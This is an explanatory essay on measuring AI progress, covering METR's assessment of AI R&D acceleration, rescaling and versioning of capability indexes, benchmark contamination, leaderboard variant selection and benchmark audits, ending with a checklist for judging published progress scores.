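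Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

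The public therefore has to rely heavily on an index whose points may not all represent the same amount of improvement. If a point gained since October 2025 represents half as much improvement as an earlier one, gaining 1.9 times as many points a year means making 0.95 times as much progress. Nobody has shown that a point now represents less improvement, and it could represent more, but the index alone can't show whether either change has happened.

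Even people who accept the scale disagree about the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a company benefits from a jump only once but keeps benefiting from a faster rate.

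In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic was catching up with an earlier change at OpenAI. On the public ECI, OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's had no similar speedup until late 2025. Large-scale reasoning training could explain both speedups if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI. That would also explain why the industry's pace has doubled about once since early 2024 instead of twice.

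METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although it thinks other factors probably influenced the initial change in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% estimate, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between METR's explanation and nostalgebraist's.

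Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, nonetheless all moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. The one who expected the fastest AI progress had previously given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress requires AI to make the search for better training methods two to three times as fast. Because that search also needs computing power for experiments, Cotra squares this figure and concludes that researchers' own work must have become four to nine times as fast. A modest error in the measured pace therefore produces a much larger error in the estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers' work.

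In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July, but agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

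### Testing a claimed acceleration

An evaluator who reports an acceleration should refit the scale with several curves and publish the result for each. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast with a logistic curve and 1.7 times as fast with a clipped line, the choice of curve hardly matters. If the clipped line gives 1.1 instead, the reported acceleration depends on assuming a logistic curve, which the data can't confirm.

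Leaving out the newest tests would show how much they affect the trend, but with fewer results, a real acceleration could be indistinguishable from noise. A better check is to run old models on new tests. Many downloadable models from 2023 still work, so evaluators could give them some of the easier reasoning benchmarks that appeared later. The early and late parts of the trend would then share more tests.

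Comparing several units helps if they don't share the same faults. The ECI and METR's horizons both rely heavily on checkable reasoning and programming tasks. Revenue is more independent, but it has other faults. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and, early in 2026, at an annual rate of 8 times. Todd points out that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's by three to four times, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased.

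The leading score on a capability index can accelerate even if no developer has sped up, because a faster-improving developer can overtake a slower one. Combined revenue can accelerate in a similar way. Suppose one company's revenue starts at 10 and multiplies by 3.5 each year, while another's starts at 1 and multiplies by 10. Their combined revenue multiplies by 4.1 in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third, although each company grows at a constant rate. Plotting each developer's scores separately shows when a change of leader caused the acceleration.

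Some useful claims don't depend on equal steps on the scale. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scores slightly below o1, released in December 2024. If those estimates are right, Kimi K2's developer was at least seven months behind, and stretching or compressing the scale wouldn't change that, because the gap is measured in months.

Evaluators can compare two developers' speeds by timing both over the same part of the scale. If one takes 20 months to get from GPT-4's level to o1's and another later takes ten, the second was twice as fast over that range, whatever the scale's units. The second may have had an easier task, though, because it could learn from the first. This method can't show whether the leading systems are improving faster than before, because their latest gains are on a part of the scale that no earlier system has covered.

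## Keeping the number trustworthy in use

Publishers of a progress score have to keep changing its tests, and those changes can move a model's score as much as a new release does. At its release, GPT-6 Astra matched GPT-5.6 Sol's 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. An early Artificial Analysis write-up, quoted by OODA Loop, described the two models' performance as "similar". The models stayed the same after that, but the tests changed. Within a week, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave Astra 53, six points more than Sol, and by late October Astra had 57.

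### Starting a new scale or revising the old one

ARC Prize releases a new version of its test whenever the puzzles become too easy for leading models, and it doesn't convert scores from one version to another. OpenAI's o3 scored about 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Doroshenko. When ARC-AGI-3 launched that spring, every leading model scored below 1%.

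The advantage of this policy is that an 85% on ARC-AGI-2 will mean the same in 2030 as it did in 2026, and nobody has to trust a linking formula. It also suits a test that changes in kind, as ARC-AGI-3 did by replacing still puzzles with games. The versions share one reference point, because ARC Prize chooses tasks that ordinary people can solve, but nobody can add together gains from different versions. The scores don't show whether going from 3% to 85% on ARC-AGI-2 was a larger or smaller advance than going from 1% to Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3.

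Artificial Analysis revises its index under the same name. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions between January and November 2026. None of the nine tests in version 5.0 was in version 4.0 in the same form. The version 3.0 scores below come from Aigazine, and most of the later ones come from Artificial Analysis' announcements. Reports give GPT-5.2 either 50 or 51 on version 4.0, and the table uses 51.

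| Model | Change of version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 73 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 to 4.0 | 73 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 70 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.1 to 4.3 | 60 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.1.1 to 4.3 | 63 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.1.1 to 4.3 | 61 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.1.1 to 4.3 | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 to 5.0 | 53 | 57 |

Adding a constant to the new scores can't make them comparable with the old ones. Between the 4.1 versions and 4.3, the four models lost 10, 12, 14 and 8 points. Adding back the average of 11 would leave errors of up to three points, and the leading models are often less than three points apart. Astra's new lead over Sol came largely from the choice of tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line that joined the index in version 4.3, Astra scored 19.2 points more than Sol. That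 test has 10% of the weight, so it alone accounts for 1.9 points of the six-point lead.

The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) matters for policy, and it grew from 3 points to 12 when the index moved to version 5.0 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its developer had not yet released the weights. Two new tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, account for almost seven of the 12 points. The questions in both are public, so the index's shift toward private tests is probably not the main reason for the wider gap. A reader who compared the two published gaps without knowing about the new tests would conclude that open-weight developers had suddenly fallen behind.

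Artificial Analysis still ranks the current leaders with its Intelligence Index, but alongside version 5.0 it launched a separate Progress Index to follow capability over time on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate based on item response theory and uses it for charts over time. Having two indexes is better because a ranking of current models should use the tests that matter now, while a historical series needs links to the old ones. American schools have both a main test and a trend test for the same reason.

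### Maintaining a score, step by step

The maintainer should set a written rule in advance for when to retire a test. The rule could be that a test is retired once the top five systems have scored within two standard errors of each other for six months, or it could use the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues. This protects the maintainer from the suspicion of dropping a test because of who was winning it.

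A test can still be useful after it is dropped from the headline score. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the leading models, but promised to keep running it on new releases. Those results can still show where weaker models stand, and they give old and new models a test in common, which can help link later versions of the score to earlier ones. On a fitted scale like the ECI, a retired test can stay in the calculation permanently, since it still separates the old models.

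New tests need a trial period during which the maintainer publishes results but doesn't count them in the score. The trial can end once perhaps ten systems from several developers have scored between 10% and 90%. Terminal-Bench-Science entered version 5.0 with 15% of the weight, although most of the open-weight models Artificial Analysis tried scored under 10% on it. The test separates the leading models well but provides little information about how far apart the weaker ones are.

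During the trial, the maintainer also runs the new test on older systems. As with any link, these should be varied and include models with downloadable weights. They should also include the last two record-holders. This can be expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per task on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort, so at that rate 500 new tasks would cost about $5,000 for one system. After correcting FrontierMath, Epoch AI at first re-ran only a selection of notable models, according to its posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

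Every published score should carry a version number and a date. Epoch AI gave FrontierMath a new version number even when it only upgraded the software that runs the test. Users have to be equally careful. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka dates the data in a gallery of models, keeps a separate entry for each version of the Intelligence Index, and leaves the version 5.0 entry blank if a model has only an older score. For a study of the same leaderboard, Zhu also recorded a hash of the data, a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it.

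How far back the maintainer can recalculate scores depends on what changed. Correcting the grading takes little work if the maintainer has saved the models' answers. After a physics test's grading was improved in November 2026, Artificial Analysis regraded every model. New tasks require new runs, which may be impossible for models that their developers have withdrawn. Those models' scores should stay on the old version, with the break clearly marked.

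The language models that grade answers also affect the scores. While version 4.0 was in use, Artificial Analysis twice had to replace a grader because its developer had discontinued it. In August 2026 it replaced three more graders and updated one of its tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Using a grader with downloadable weights would avoid forced replacements, though it might make more mistakes than the best available model.

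Announcements should give old and new scores for the same systems and explain which rankings changed. They should also come early. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version a month later and kept the old one online.

Timing can raise doubts even about a sensible change. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. It then released version 4.2 on September 4, the day after Astra's launch. It had been planning a new version for months, and there is no sign that it meant to favour Astra, but announcing the date in advance would have removed that doubt.

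### When models have seen the questions

If test questions get into a model's training data, its score can rise without any gain in general ability. The usual sign is a lower score on fresh or secret questions of the same difficulty, especially if one developer's models drop more than other developers' models. A drop shared by all models may only mean that the new questions are harder.

Test leaks can affect results even when the ranking of models is stable. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses benchmark results to estimate how fast the price of AI falls when quality is held constant. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved each year. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the order of the models (a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the estimate by 0.49 log points a year.

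Contamination often grows with time, so it can exaggerate progress even when it leaves the ranking of models correct. Suppose the best model's true log-odds of success rise by 1 each year, and leaked questions add another 0.3 each year. Each new model still ranks correctly above the last, but measured progress is 30% faster than true progress.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Developers can also improve a published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) accused the voting site Arena of making this easy for large companies. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Arena had also stopped showing many older models to users without announcing it,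 which makes old and new ratings harder to compare.

A company that can choose among variants gains an advantage from luck alone. If 27 equally good variants each get a rating with a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, and the copies' ratings differed by 17 points, with four other models between them. In another experiment, they trained a model on Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

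Arena's operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every developer. They estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants would add only about 11 points, and that this advantage would disappear as users cast new votes after the release. They also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a few hundred prompts, so a gain there is not the same as a gain on Arena.

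The reply is convincing about luck, since new votes don't repeat the old errors, but it is weaker on tuning. A variant that really pleases voters will keep its advantage however many votes it gets, even if it is no better at anything else. For example, the Llama 4 model that came second on Arena was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released came 32nd when Arena tested it. Readers should therefore check that the model with the high score is one they can use.

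### Different settings for the same model

The same model can get very different scores from different testers. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath with the company's own tools, while Epoch AI measured 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better tools, more computation, or a different set of problems. Even on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, one model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration, The Decoder reports. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, changing only the software around the model changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

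Effort settings make a larger difference. On version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much. That 23-point range is almost twice the gap between the leader and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A chart that shows each developer's highest setting therefore combines gains from better models with gains from spending more on each answer. Also plotting scores at a fixed cost per task would help separate the two.

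### What audits have found

Faulty questions are common even in tests written by experts. Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath found errors in 42% of the problems. In the first three tiers, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five. Scores rose after the corrections, so the errors had mainly made models look weaker than they were.

Question-by-question results can reveal such faults. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked six models of increasing strength each question 20 times. Stronger models should do better on a sound question, so the researchers flagged questions where success fell as model strength rose, by more than chance would explain. They flagged 48% to 58% of the questions on GPQA and 4% to 8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Flagged questions still need checking, because a tempting wrong answer can fool a middling model more often than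 a weak one that guesses. On GSM8K, the share flagged ranged from 4% to 28% depending on which six models they used.

Wider reviews suggest that many test authors check their tests too little. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, which means that the test measures what its authors say it measures, and 16.0% reported uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing models, as Zhu notes. The Oxford Internet Institute lists the reviewers' recommendations, which include defining the ability being tested precisely and choosing tasks that represent it. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not report statistical significance.

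Epoch AI began publishing its own reviews of benchmarks in October 2026 to give users a consistent source of information on their quality. In one early batch, it graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information to judge four others, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common serious flaws are. But if a specialist couldn't find enough information to judge half of them, an ordinary reader is unlikely to be able to judge them either.

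### Tests chosen to separate the current favourites

Maintainers prefer questions on which the leading models differ. For version 5.0, Artificial Analysis started with 70 physics questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%. If both models can also solve the other 30, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set. Removing the easy questions would then have widened the gap from 15 points to 27.

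Choosing questions because particular models failed them is riskier. Suppose two equally able models each solve half of a large pool, with no pattern to which questions they get right. If the test makers keep only the questions that one model failed, that model starts at zero while the other still scores 50%. Humanity's Last Exam screened questions this way against several leading models of 2024, so those models' low scores were partly a result of the screening. A new model scoring much higher on the screened test than on other tests of the same skill is a warning sign. Screening with a varied group of models, then leaving that group out of the first comparison, would reduce the problem.

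### Defences and their costs

Secret tasks are the most common defence against training on the test. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5.0. A maintainer can also use the same secret tasks as anchors in every version. But testing a model through a company's servers means sending the company the questions, so anchors gradually lose their secrecy and need replacing. Developers may also have access to "private" questions. OpenAI owns 300 of the FrontierMath questions it commissioned and has the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Outsiders also can't find mistakes in questions they can't see, which may help to explain why so many mistakes remained in FrontierMath for so long.

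Fresh tasks avoid leaks for a while. Neither old nor new models have trained on them, so the maintainer can run both groups and compare the gap in their scores with the gap on the old test. A much smaller gap suggests that leaks had inflated the newer models' scores. The comparison costs money and depends on old models staying available. It also fails if the tasks are so hard that every old model scores zero.

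Having one operator run every test removes most differences in tools and settings, but the operator's mistakes then affect the whole scale. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave programs on one scientific coding test 60 seconds to run, and so failed some that were correct but slow. It raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results. A second operator can catch such problems by repeating a sample of the tests, at a fraction of the full cost. Publishing the test code also helps, as Epoch AI does for several of its benchmarks.

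Publishing which questions each model got right lets outsiders check almost everything else. They can look for faulty or duplicate questions, calculate their own uncertainty ranges and refit the scale with a different curve. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method released in September 2026, audits benchmarks question by question to find out which abilities they measure. Maintainers can replace the questions with code numbers to keep them secret, but a developer that saved its model's answers might still match them to the published results and learn which were correct. Releasing the results a few months late, or only for questions about to be retired, would limit the damage.

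### A checklist for a published progress score

1. What is the number supposed to measure, and which tests and weights go into it?
2. Do the scores being compared come from the same version, calculated on the same date?
3. If the tests changed, which systems took both sets, and how did the maintainer link them?
4. Has a model from a year ago kept its score? If not, does the maintainer explain why?
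5. Who ran the tests, and with what tools, effort setting and budget? Is the score a measurement or an estimate?
6. Is the model that earned the score the one that people can use?
7. Is the difference between two models larger than its uncertainty, including the uncertainty from linking?
8. How many of the tests still separate the leading models?
9. Who has seen the questions, and do models do equally well on fresh or secret ones?
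10. How many variants did the developer try, and did it have to publish all the results?
11. Has anyone independent checked the questions and the answer key?
12. Did the newest tests join the score just before or after an important release, and does the conclusion hold without them?
13. If the claim is about the pace of progress, does it hold on another reasonable scale?
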